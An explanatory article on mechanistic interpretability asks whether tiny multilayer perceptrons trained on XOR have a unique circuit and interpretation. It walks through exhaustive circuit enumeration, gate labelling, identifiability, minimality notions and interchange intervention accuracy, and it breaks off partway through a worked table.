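# Exhaustive enumeration of circuits and algorithms in small trained neural networks

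## The question of a unique explanation, and why tiny networks can test it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training starts from random numerical weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, and nobody can read it directly from the weights. Researchers look for a simpler description of the network, consisting of a procedure that a person could follow and the parts of the network that carry it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), the central study on this topic, calls the procedure the "what" and its place in the network the "where".

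The field has no settled definition of a correct description of a network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation as one reason the work is hard to scale and generalize. Researchers instead accept a description if it passes partial tests. Several different descriptions of the same network might pass the same tests, and in a large network it is very hard to find out whether they do. In a network of about ten neurons, a computer can try all the candidates.

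### Multilayer perceptrons and logic gates

The networks small enough for this are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. If the curve is steep, the neuron's output is close to 0 for a negative sum and close to 1 for a positive one. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

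The tasks are logic gates, functions that take two bits and return one. Six of them matter here:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR | XOR | NAND | NOR | x₁ implies x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single neuron can compute five of the six. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1/2 is positive when at least one input is 1, so a neuron with these weights computes OR. Replacing −1/2 with −3/2 gives AND. Flipping all the signs turns OR into NOR and AND into NAND, and −x₁ + x₂ + 1/2 gives implication.

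XOR is the exception. Write the neuron's sum as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and let the output be 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. XOR then requires:

- output 0 on (0,0): b ≤ 0
- output 0 on (1,1): w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0
- output 1 on (1,0): w₁ + b > 0
- output 1 on (0,1): w₂ + b > 0

Adding the two conditions for output 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the two for output 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No weights satisfy both, so a network for XOR needs at least one hidden layer. This makes XOR a useful test case, because the network has an intermediate computation to explain.

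### Two readings of one network

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the central study, gives an example that needs only a little algebra. The network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, and its weights were set by hand instead of trained. Hidden neuron h₁ copies x₁, h₂ copies x₂, and h₃ computes AND(x₁, x₂). The output neuron fires when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 1/2 is positive, which happens only for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0). In the example, a professor gives the weights to two students, Alice and Bob, and asks them how the network computes XOR.

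Alice regroups the output neuron's sum as (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃) − 1/2. The term h₁ − h₃ equals 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ − h₃ equals 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. A neuron that adds two bits and subtracts 1/2 computes OR. She concludes that the network detects "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and outputs 1 if either holds.

Bob regroups the same sum as (1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) − 3/2. The first bracket is NAND(x₁, x₂), the second is OR(x₁, x₂), and the output neuron, with its −3/2, computes their AND. He concludes that the network checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1.

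Both students have the arithmetic right but disagree about what the output neuron does. The post concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. In both readings, h₃ contributes to both intermediate signals. If we add a rule that no neuron may serve two signals at once, Bob's formula still works, because h₃ alone determines NAND, and h₁ and h₂ together determine OR. Alice's formula fails, because each of her signals depends on at least two of the three hidden neurons. An extra rule can therefore rule out one of the two explanations. The number of explanations a network has depends on the rules they must obey, so any claim about whether an explanation is unique has to state those rules.

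### Circuit, mapping, explanation

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that contains a path from input to output. For example, an MLP with layer sizes (2, 3, 3, 1) has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Here k, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, is 3, and n, the number of gates to compute, is 1. Each layer is fully connected to the next, which gives 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections.

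A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections. For example, we can keep only the top and bottom neurons of the first hidden column and the middle neuron of the second. This leaves seven connections: four from the inputs, two between the hidden columns, and one into the output. We can also remove one of these, such as the line from x₂ to the top neuron, which leaves a circuit with three hidden neurons and six connections. The choice of neurons is the circuit's node mask, and the choice of connections between them is its edge mask. The usual test is to run the circuit alone and compare its output with the full network's. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ.

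A circuit identifies where in the network a computation happens, but not the steps it follows. A candidate algorithm specifies those steps as a Boolean formula with intermediate gates, such as Bob's AND(NAND(x₁, x₂), OR(x₁, x₂)). A mapping connects the formula to the network by assigning groups of neurons to the formula's variables and translating their activations into 0s and 1s. For Bob's formula, a mapping could assign h₃ to the NAND variable and read an activation near 0 as a 1. Researchers can test a mapping by intervening on matching parts of the network and formula and measuring how often the outputs still agree. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

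An explanation is an algorithm together with its location in the network. Méloux and colleagues use the term "computational abstraction" for the same thing.

### Speaking of "the circuit"

Much of the literature on language models assumes that a behaviour has only one circuit. A well-known example is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in 2023. In 2024, the NeurIPS paper *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* called it "the Indirect Object Identification circuit". Méloux and colleagues collected similar quotations in an appendix.

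The definite article is weak evidence on its own, since it may just be a convenient label, and Wang and colleagues wrote "a circuit" in their title. The way researchers score circuits is better evidence. Conmy and colleagues, who published an automatic method for finding circuits in 2023, judged it partly by how well the connections it picked out matched those of benchmark circuits. Under this kind of score, every departure from the benchmark counts as a mistake, even one that reproduces the network's behaviour equally well. That makes sense only if the benchmark is the one right answer, or close to it.

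Méloux and colleagues call the underlying assumption "explanatory unicity". They trace it partly to psychology, since people prefer a single coherent story and feel that they have not understood when given several incompatible ones. They contrast it with the pluralism of some philosophers of science, who hold that the world is too complex for one comprehensive explanation. How much the assumption matters depends on what the explanation is for. On their conference poster, they allow that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation, and say the problem lies in claiming to *understand* it.

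### Identifiability

Statisticians and economists call this property "identifiability". According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949. He wanted to separate two reasons why data might fail to answer a question. The sample may be too small, or no amount of that kind of data could answer the question.

The interpretability work draws on the formal treatment in *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971), which covers models with finitely many parameters. A set of notes on the article, *Rothenberg (1971)*, gives the definitions in general form. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A structure is identifiable if no other structure is observationally equivalent to it.

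The standard example of a failure takes two lines:

y ~ Normal(μ, 1)
μ = θ₁ + θ₂

In a model where the data y depend on two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, only through their sum, the pairs (1, 2), (0, 3) and (−1000, 1003) predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the guide to the statistics program Stan, reports a fit of this type of model with no prior information about the two parameters. The middle 90 percent of the values Stan drew for one parameter ranged from about −2,300 to 6,000, compared with about −0.01 to 0.33 for the sum.

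Rothenberg's main theorem can detect the problem without fitting the model. Under mild conditions, a parameter vector is identifiable within its neighbourhood exactly when the information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about each parameter, is nonsingular. In the two-line model, every entry of that matrix is 1 for a single observation. The determinant is 1·1 − 1·1 = 0, so the matrix is singular and the parameters are not identifiable.

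Identifiability carries over to networks if explanations replace parameters and the results of a fixed set of tests replace the data. It then means that exactly one explanation passes the tests. Basse and Bojinov's general definition distinguishes between a quantity that is identifiable at one particular observation and one that is identifiable everywhere, for every observation that could occur. Similarly, some trained networks may have only one explanation that passes, while others have many. One network with two such explanations is enough to show that the tests do not guarantee uniqueness, but measuring how often uniqueness fails requires many networks.

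### Four questions, and what it takes to answer them

Interpretability researchers work in two orders, and each order raises its own pair of questions. In a circuit-first search (Méloux and colleagues write "where-then-what"), the researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it by assigning a logic gate and a threshold to each of its neurons, consistently with their activations. The questions are:

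- Is the circuit unique?
- Given a circuit, is its interpretation unique?

An algorithm-first search ("what-then-where") starts from a formula and looks for it inside the network. There the questions are:

- Is the algorithm unique?
- Given an algorithm, is its location in the network unique?

Nobody can check every candidate circuit in a large model. A network with just 1,000 connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets of connections, a number with 302 digits, and current language models have billions of weights. Researchers therefore use heuristics, such as starting from the full network and repeatedly deleting the connection that seems to matter least until the behaviour starts to degrade. This kind of search finds one circuit and leaves nearly all the others unexamined.

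If two runs of a heuristic search end on different circuits that both pass the tests, the behaviour has more than one circuit. In practice even this can be disputed, because circuits in large models usually reproduce the behaviour only approximately, and a defender of uniqueness can argue that one of the two is the better approximation. If every run ends on the same circuit, the heuristic may be following the same search path each time. No number of runs can show that a circuit is the only one, or how many there are. Testing the circuit more carefully does not help if the tests are applied to that circuit alone. The tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* do not require a search through the space of circuits, which keeps the computation manageable, but another circuit could pass them without being noticed.

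The 18 connections in the (2, 3, 3, 1) network have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets. An ordinary computer can test each subset on all four Boolean inputs, which takes about a million runs of a very small network. This gives a complete list of the circuits with zero error on those inputs. The search cannot miss a circuit as a heuristic might, because it tries every subset. There are also no unseen Boolean inputs that could distinguish between the circuits on the list. In Koopmans's terms, the ambiguity that remains on those inputs is a problem of identification and is not caused by a small sample.

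Algorithms are harder to enumerate completely than circuits. Infinitely many formulas compute XOR, if only because one can keep adding double negations, so a complete list needs a limit on formula depth. Finding two surviving formulas within any limit would show that the explanation is not unique, but finding only one would establish uniqueness only among formulas up to that depth.

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and carried out both kinds of enumeration on them, in a study published at ICLR 2025. Two works from 2026 build on it. "Which Circuit is it?", a LessWrong series whose fourth entry is *Comparing across possible worlds*, looks for tests for choosing among the circuits of such networks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an abstract presented at ICLR 2026, varies the architecture, training and task to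 find the conditions under which several equivalent circuits appear.

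## Circuit-first search: testing every subnetwork and reading it as logic gates

In a tiny network, both steps of a circuit-first search can be exhaustive. Even a network this small can have several perfect circuits, and each circuit can have several labellings, so the number of explanations can grow quickly.

### Cutting out a circuit

A node mask and an edge mask specify what each candidate keeps. We delete the rest and run what remains as a network of its own, without any retraining. A kept neuron j computes

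a_j = σ( Σᵢ m_ij · w_ij · a_i + b_j )

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight from i to j, b_j is the bias of neuron j, and σ is the nonlinear function. The edge mask value m_ij is 1 if the connection from i to j is kept and 0 if it is deleted.

We then compute the error of the circuit C against the full network N on a set D of test inputs:

circuit error = (number of inputs x in D with C(x) ≠ N(x)) / (number of inputs in D)

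With two input bits, D has four members, so the circuit error can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. For example, the output neuron of the hand-built network in *Paper Spotlight* fires when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 1/2 is positive. If we delete h₃, the neuron that computes AND, the sum becomes h₁ + h₂ − 1/2, and the circuit computes OR. OR and XOR differ only on the input (1,1), so the circuit error is 1/4.

A circuit's outputs are compared with the network's outputs rather than the truth table of XOR, because the aim is to explain what the network does. The network's outputs match the truth table if it has learned XOR without mistakes. If the network gave the wrong output on (1,1), a perfect circuit would have to give the same wrong output.

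Méloux and colleagues also give a version of the error for outputs that are probabilities. It replaces the count of disagreements with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single input x it is

Σ_y p_N(y|x) · log( p_N(y|x) / p_C(y|x) )

where p_N(y|x) and p_C(y|x) are the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to output y. Suppose the network gives the output 1 a probability of 0.98. A circuit that gives it 0.97 has a divergence of about 0.002, and a circuit that gives it 0.60 has a divergence of about 0.42. Both circuits have zero error if we round the outputs to 0 or 1.

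The KL version can therefore separate circuits that the simple count treats as equal. But almost any deletion shifts the probabilities a little, so hardly any circuit smaller than the network has a divergence of exactly zero. The number of acceptable circuits then depends on how much divergence the researcher chooses to allow. Counting disagreements on Boolean inputs avoids this problem but is a coarser test.

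### What deletion does to a bias

Deleting the rest can leave a neuron with no incoming connections. Its bias alone can still make it fire. We can either let it keep sending this constant output to the next layer or treat the neuron as deleted too.

The choice can decide whether a circuit is perfect. For example, a network with steep sigmoids might have one hidden neuron that computes NAND and another that computes OR. A third hidden neuron has two incoming weights of 0.1 and a bias of 2, so its activation is always close to 1. The output neuron adds the three activations and subtracts 5/2. The result is positive only when NAND and OR are both 1, so the network computes XOR.

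If the third neuron loses its two incoming connections but keeps its bias, its activation is still close to 1 and the circuit error is 0. If the neuron is removed too, the output neuron's sum is never positive, so the circuit always outputs 0 and the circuit error is 1/2. In their paper, Méloux and colleagues say only that they remove the excluded nodes and edges, so a neuron that the node mask keeps but the edge mask cuts off could be treated either way.

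Researchers face the same choice in language models, where they usually "ablate" the parts outside a circuit, which means replacing their activations with something uninformative, such as zero or an average. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong post about work from 2024, identifies six ways in which such experiments vary and tries the variations on three published circuits. The circuits' scores were highly sensitive to these details. One of the three, the circuit for indirect object identification, reportedly accounts for 87 percent of the difference in score between the two candidate names, but that figure applies to one particular way of running the experiment.

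An exhaustive search has the same weakness. It tests every candidate under only one deletion rule, and a different rule could give a different list of perfect circuits.

### How many candidates there are

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each and one output has 2k connections from the inputs, k² between the hidden layers and k into the output, for a total of k² + 3k. Each connection can be kept or removed.

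Many of the resulting subsets are redundant. If a hidden neuron has no outgoing connection, it makes no difference which of its incoming connections we keep. We can count the circuits without such loose ends, meaning those in which every kept hidden neuron lies on a path from an input to the output. For each neuron in the first hidden layer there are two possibilities:

- We drop it, which can happen in one way.
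- We keep it, with at least one of its two incoming connections (3 ways) and at least one of its k outgoing connections (2ᵏ − 1 ways).

These choices determine the rest of the circuit. A neuron in the second hidden layer stays if a connection reaches it, and it must then keep its connection to the output. The number of circuits is therefore (1 + 3(2ᵏ − 1))ᵏ − 1, where the final −1 removes the case where we drop everything.

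| k | Connections | Subsets of connections | Circuits without loose ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 99 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 10,647 |
| 4 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 4,477,455 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 7,339,040,223 |

In the last column, a neuron with no incoming connections counts as removed. If it instead keeps its bias and outputs a constant, some of the excluded subsets become separate candidates again.

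Exhaustive search is only practical for very small networks because the number of subsets grows so quickly. Going from three neurons per layer to five adds only four hidden neurons but multiplies the number of subsets by about four million. Méloux and colleagues used a sparsity cutoff in their larger runs.

The table also makes it less surprising that several circuits pass. A function of two bits has four outputs, so a circuit can compute only 2⁴ = 16 different functions. At k = 3 there are 10,647 circuits, so at least 666 of them must compute the same function. This does not show that many circuits compute XOR. A circuit needs suitable weights in several places to compute XOR, whereas a damaged circuit easily ends up with a constant output. The number of circuits that compute XOR depends on the trained weights, so we have to run the search to find it.

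### Reading a neuron as a gate

A perfect circuit consists of weights and activations, not logical steps. To interpret it, we choose a threshold for each neuron and count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. We then look for a logic gate that produces the same bits.

Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer with these activations:

| Input | Activation | Bit at threshold 0.3 | Bit at threshold 0.7 |
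| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate with a threshold of 0.3 and an AND gate with a threshold of 0.7, and its activations give no reason to prefer either reading. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 split the activations the same way as 0.3, so all three must count as one choice to keep the total finite.

If the activations for 01 and 10 differ, a third reading is possible. A neuron with activations 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be read as OR at a threshold of 0.25, a copy of x₁ at 0.5, and AND at 0.75.

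A steep sigmoid narrows the reasonable choices of threshold but doesn't rule out the others. In the hand-built network of *Paper Spotlight*, h₃ computes AND with a steepness of 25. Its activation is about 0.000004 on the inputs 01 and 10, and billions of times smaller on 00. With a threshold of one billionth, the neuron would be read as an OR gate. Few people would accept that reading, and a search can exclude it by requiring a minimum gap between the activations on either side of the threshold, but that requirement also affects the count.

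### Consistency from layer to layer

We cannot choose the readings independently, because each layer's gates must work on the bits from the previous layer. A mapping is consistent if, for every neuron in the circuit and every test input, applying the neuron's gate to the bits of the neurons that feed into it gives the neuron's own bit. The first bits are the inputs themselves, and the output neuron's bit must equal the network's output.

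The search goes through the circuit layer by layer. It lists the possible readings of the first hidden layer, tries every combination of them, looks for gates in the next layer that fit each combination, and drops a combination when no gate fits.

A small circuit shows how this works. It has two neurons in the first hidden layer, h₁ and h₂, both connected to x₁ and x₂. They feed one neuron in the second hidden layer, g, which feeds the output. That makes seven connections. The weights are:

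- h₁ = σ(2.2x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 2.2)
- h₂ = σ(−3x₁ − 3x₂ + 4)
- g = σ(40h₁ + 40h₂ − 46)
- output = σ(20g − 10)

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | g | Output, rounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 |

The circuit computes XOR. The output neuron copies g, so g must itself have the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, which a threshold of 0.5 provides. We can read h₁ as OR or AND, as before. We can read h₂ as NAND with a threshold of 0.4, or as NOR with a threshold of 0.85. That leaves four combinations to check:

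| h₁ | h₂ | What g would have to do | Gate for g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | NAND | give 1 when both bits are 1, and 0 when only one is | AND |
| OR | NOR | give both 1 and 0 for the bits (1,0) | none |
| AND | NAND | give both 0 and 1 for the bits (0,1) | none |
| AND | NOR | give 1 when both bits are 0, and 0 when only one is 1 | NOR |

The second combination fails because h₁ and h₂ have the bits (1,0) on the inputs 01, 10 and 11. XOR requires a different output on 11 than on 01 and 10, and no gate can give different outputs for the same bits. The third combination fails for the same reason on 00 and 01.

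Two combinations survive, and they give two formulas:

- AND(OR(x₁, x₂), NAND(x₁, x₂))
- NOR(AND(x₁, x₂), NOR(x₁, x₂))

The same circuit, with the same weights and activations, therefore has at least two consistent interpretations, and they disagree about all three hidden neurons. The result does not depend on placing the thresholds very precisely, since every threshold in the example lies in a gap of about 0.25 or more. Whether the two formulas differ in substance or only in notation is a separate question.

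### Why the number of interpretations grows

The example is also ambiguous because some pairs of bits never occur. If h₁ and h₂ are read as OR and NAND, they are never both 0, so the activations don't show what g would do with (0,0). AND gives 0 for that pair and XNOR, the negation of XOR, gives 1, but the two gates agree on every other pair, so g could be either. If h₁ and h₂ are read as AND and NOR, they are never both 1. NOR and XNOR differ only on (1,1), so g could again be either gate. If the search includes XNOR in its list of gates, the circuit therefore has four interpretations instead of two.

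The gaps get larger as neurons receive more connections. A neuron with three incoming connections could receive eight combinations of bits, but the network has only four possible inputs, so at most four of the eight combinations occur. The gate's output on the other four or more is undetermined. If we allow every Boolean function of three bits as a gate, at least 2⁴ = 16 of them fit any consistent choice of thresholds. Allowing fewer gates reduces this number.

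Threshold choices multiply in the same way. Six hidden neurons with three possible readings each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The consistency rule removes some of them, but each remaining combination can have several interpretations, depending on the choice of gates.

Checking for consistency can leave more than one interpretation. A wrong label near the input can cause a contradiction further on, and in the example this rules out half of the combinations. But a change to one neuron's reading can survive if a change to another neuron compensates for it. Switching h₁ from OR to AND fails if h₂ stays as NAND, but succeeds if we also switch h₂ to NOR.

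### The counts for two XOR networks

Méloux and colleagues report complete counts for two different networks trained on XOR, one in the main text of their paper and one in the appendix. The averages and totals concern interpretations of perfect circuits:

| Network | Perfect circuits | Average interpretations per circuit | Total interpretations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main text | 85 | 535.8 | 45,543 |
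| Appendix | 59 | about 1,936 | 114,230 |

Neither step gives a unique answer in either network. The main-text network has 85 perfect circuits, and a typical one has several hundred interpretations.

The appendix network has fewer perfect circuits but about two and a half times as many interpretations, so the number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of interpretations. A test that removes half the circuits may remove more or less than half the interpretations, depending on which circuits it removes.

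The number of interpretations also varies widely between circuits. Circuit 8 of the appendix network has 24, so the other 58 average about 1,969. Larger circuits probably account for much of the total, because they have more neurons to label and more incoming connections per neuron.

The figure of 45,543 has meaning only under the counting rules that produced it, and it may reflect those rules more than the ambiguity of the network. Changing the rules about thresholds and permitted gates can change the count by a large factor, as the seven-connection example shows on a small scale, and many of the 85 circuits may differ from one another only by a connection that hardly matters. This casts more doubt on the size of the number than on the finding that there is no unique explanation. A unique explanation would require rules that reduce the 85 circuits to one and the several hundred interpretations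 of that circuit to one, and those rules would need a justification other than the wish for a single answer.

### What the interpretation step misses

The counting rules are too strict in one respect, because the search assigns each gate to a single neuron, while a network can also spread a gate over several. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their search undercounts for this reason.

Alice and Bob's network illustrates the problem. Its hidden neurons are almost binary, so with ordinary thresholds h₁ is a copy of x₁, h₂ is a copy of x₂, and h₃ is AND. The output neuron then becomes a single three-input gate, such as "h₁ or h₂, but not h₃". This interpretation is valid, but it is neither Alice's nor Bob's. Bob's OR signal is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, and both of Alice's intermediate signals are differences between two neurons. A search that labels neurons one at a time cannot find either formula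 in this network, because it would need to map groups of neurons to variables.

The search also allows only one threshold per neuron, so some perfect circuits have no interpretation. For example, the neuron with activations 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 can feed two neurons in the second hidden layer, the first firing when that activation is above 0.3 and the second when it is above 0.7. If the output neuron fires only when the first is active and the second is not, it fires on the inputs 01 and 10, so the circuit computes XOR.

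It works because the first neuron has three levels, low, middle and high, and the next layer uses all three. One threshold reduces these to two. Reading the neuron as OR gives 01 and 11 the same bit, while reading it as AND gives 00 and 01 the same bit. Either way, the rest of the circuit can't distinguish those two inputs, so no consistent mapping exists, even though the circuit is easy to describe as counting the ones in the input and firing if there is exactly one. Under the rules of the search, this circuit would count as perfect in the first step but add nothing to the total in the second.

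The number of consistent mappings therefore differs from the number of reasonable explanations. It leaves out explanations with distributed gates or more than two levels per neuron, and it counts separately some that a reader might dismiss as variants of each other.

### Choosing the sparsest circuit

One obvious way to choose among the 85 circuits is to pick the smallest. Méloux and colleagues raise this idea as Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is best. *Paper Spotlight* suggests that people's preference for a single story is really a preference for explanations that take little computation and are built from parts they already know.

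To apply the rule, we need to define "smallest". The three-level circuit has one neuron in the first hidden layer and two in the second, with six connections. The circuit from the worked example has two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, with seven connections. Both have three neurons, so the three-level circuit is smaller only if we count connections.

In a network with two hidden layers, a circuit needs at least six connections to compute XOR, as long as the neurons' nonlinear function never decreases. It needs at least seven if it has only one neuron in the second hidden layer, and at least six if it has two, because each of the three stages then needs at least two connections. So if a trained network contains a working three-level circuit, a rule that minimises connections will choose it, even though the interpretation step can't express it in logic gates.

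There is also the question of which alternatives a circuit has to beat. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit among those that preserve the network's output:

- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of all.
- A subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller circuit that also works.
- A locally minimal circuit stops working if we remove any single component.
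- A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component that we cannot remove.

The paper illustrates these notions with a toy network that outputs the XOR of five components, v₁ to v₅. The output always equals x₂, v₁ alone is enough to produce it, and the other components can cancel in pairs. We can choose the components ourselves to see how much the notions differ. Let v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, and v₄ = v₅ = XOR(x₁, x₂). A deleted component contributes 0.

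Eight of the 32 subsets then output x₂:

- v₁ alone
- v₁ with v₂ and v₃
- v₁ with v₄ and v₅
- all five components
- four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅, since XOR(x₁, XOR(x₁, x₂)) = x₂

The circuit containing just v₁ is the only cardinally minimal one. Five circuits are subset-minimal: v₁ and the four pairs, none of which contains a smaller circuit that works. All eight circuits, including the full network, are locally minimal, since removing any single component changes the output.

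In this example, a heuristic search that deletes one component at a time would stop before its first deletion and return the whole network as a minimal circuit. Only the cardinal notion gives a unique circuit, and in general we can be sure a circuit is the smallest only by ruling out all smaller ones. An exhaustive search can do that in a tiny network.

Even then there can be ties. The 2026 LessWrong series that repeats the enumeration trained a network with two neurons in each hidden layer, and only ten connections, on XOR. Several node masks still had perfect circuits, and many of these circuits were not contained in one another, so deleting superfluous parts would not turn one into another. The series also tried keeping the circuit with the fewest connections, but within a single node mask it found two perfect circuits with the same number of connections arranged differently. Comparing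 circuits across node masks was even less straightforward.

We could break such a tie with another rule, such as preferring larger weights or fewer neurons in the first layer, but it is hard to see why any of these rules should track what the network does. The same doubt applies to sparsity. In the network with five components, v₁ alone reproduces the output, but the full network also runs v₂ to v₅, and its output is right only because those four cancel out. If something disturbed v₂ without disturbing v₃, the network's output would change and the circuit's would not. The sparsest circuit is therefore the shortest account of the outputs on the test inputs, but it may leave out parts of the intact network that help produce them.

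Even a unique sparsest circuit would identify only where the computation happens, not which logic gates it uses. The seven-connection circuit has two interpretations even when we allow only a short list of gates, and circuit 8 has 24. We would need a second simplicity rule to choose between interpretations, and that rule could also produce ties. The two formulas for the seven-connection circuit, for example, both have three gates and the same depth.

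Another approach is to make the network sparse during training, in the hope that fewer alternative circuits survive. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested two such methods on small MLPs with Boolean tasks. L1 regularization penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Orthogonalization pushes sets of weights to be at right angles to each other. Both methods correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit.

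## Algorithm-first search: listing formulas and looking for them in the network

An algorithm-first search starts from a formula and looks for places in the network where its intermediate gates could be. We then overwrite some neurons' activations, without deleting any neurons, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

### Generating the list of formulas

A Boolean formula is a tree, with the inputs at the leaves and the final gate at the root. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the root. Bob's formula for XOR, AND(NAND(x₁, x₂), OR(x₁, x₂)), has depth 2.

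Méloux and colleagues build their candidate formulas recursively from AND, OR and negation. The first level combines x₁ and x₂ into AND, OR and their negations, NAND and NOR. The second level combines these gates with each other and with the inputs, and the third level does the same with everything built so far. Two formulas that differ only in the order of a gate's inputs count as one. The researchers then keep only the formulas that compute XOR.

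If we allow negated gates but not negated inputs, only two formulas of depth 2 compute XOR, and they come first on the list: Bob's and NOR(AND(x₁, x₂), NOR(x₁, x₂)). Depth 3 adds longer formulas, such as number 39, AND(NOR(AND(x₁, x₂), NOR(x₁, x₂)), OR(x₁, x₂)). Its first argument already computes XOR, so the outer AND changes nothing. Up to depth 3, the list has 56 formulas.

### The assumption about depth

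Formula depth is limited to 3 because the (2, 3, 3, 1) network has three layers that compute. Méloux and colleagues assume that each neuron encodes an AND gate, an OR gate or a copy of an earlier value. Under this assumption, a network of depth d can only run formulas of depth d or less. Negation doesn't need its own layer, because flipping the signs of some weights is enough. Copying lets the network run shallower formulas too. For example, Bob's formula needs two layers, and a neuron in the third can copy the result.

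The assumption concerns how we read neurons, and real neurons can do more. Take a neuron that adds three bits and subtracts 3/2. It fires when at least two of the bits are 1. With two-input gates, the same function needs a formula of depth 3:

OR(AND(a, b), AND(c, OR(a, b)))

A single neuron can therefore compute what would take three levels of gates, and a three-layer network could compute formulas well beyond depth 3. The list of 56 does not include these deeper formulas.

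*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, for any Boolean circuit, we can efficiently build an MLP that computes the same function, so this is possible for every formula on the list. But the proof builds the network to suit the circuit, so it doesn't establish whether a formula fits into two hidden layers of three neurons, or whether training would produce it. To find out which formulas a particular trained network could be running, we have to test them on that network.

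### Interchange interventions

The test needs two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the source and record the activations of a chosen group of neurons. Then we run it on the base, but set that group to the recorded activations. We also evaluate the formula on the base, but give one intermediate variable the value it has on the source. If the group of neurons plays the role of that variable, the network and the formula should give the same output.

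For example, write Bob's formula as

XOR = P AND Q, with P = x₁ OR x₂ and Q = NOT(x₁ AND x₂)

On the base input 11, P is 1 and Q is 0, so the output is 0. On the source input 01, Q is 1. If we keep P from the base and take Q from the source, the formula gives 1 AND 1 = 1, so the intervention must change the output from 0 to 1.

We can try this on the hand-built network in *Paper Spotlight*, whose output neuron fires when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 1/2 is positive. Suppose we assign Q to h₃, the neuron that computes AND. On the base input 11, all three neurons are 1 and the sum is −1/2, so the output is 0. On the source input 01, h₃ is 0. When we copy that value into the base run, the sum becomes 1 + 1 − 0 − 1/2 = 3/2 and the output is 1, as the formula requires.

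The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs that agree in this way. For a variable V and the group of neurons G assigned to it,

IIA(V) = (number of pairs (b, s) with N(b; G ← s) = A(b; V ← s)) / (number of pairs)

Here N(b; G ← s) is the network's output on the base b with G set to its activations on the source s, and A(b; V ← s) is the formula's output on b with V set to its value on s. Two input bits allow four bases and four sources, so there are 16 pairs. Méloux and colleagues credit the measure to a 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues.

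### What a useless neuron scores

The table shows the formula's output for each pair when Q comes from the source. An asterisk marks an output that differs from the base's output without an intervention.

| Base | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0* |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0* |
| 11 | 1* | 1* | 1* | 0 |

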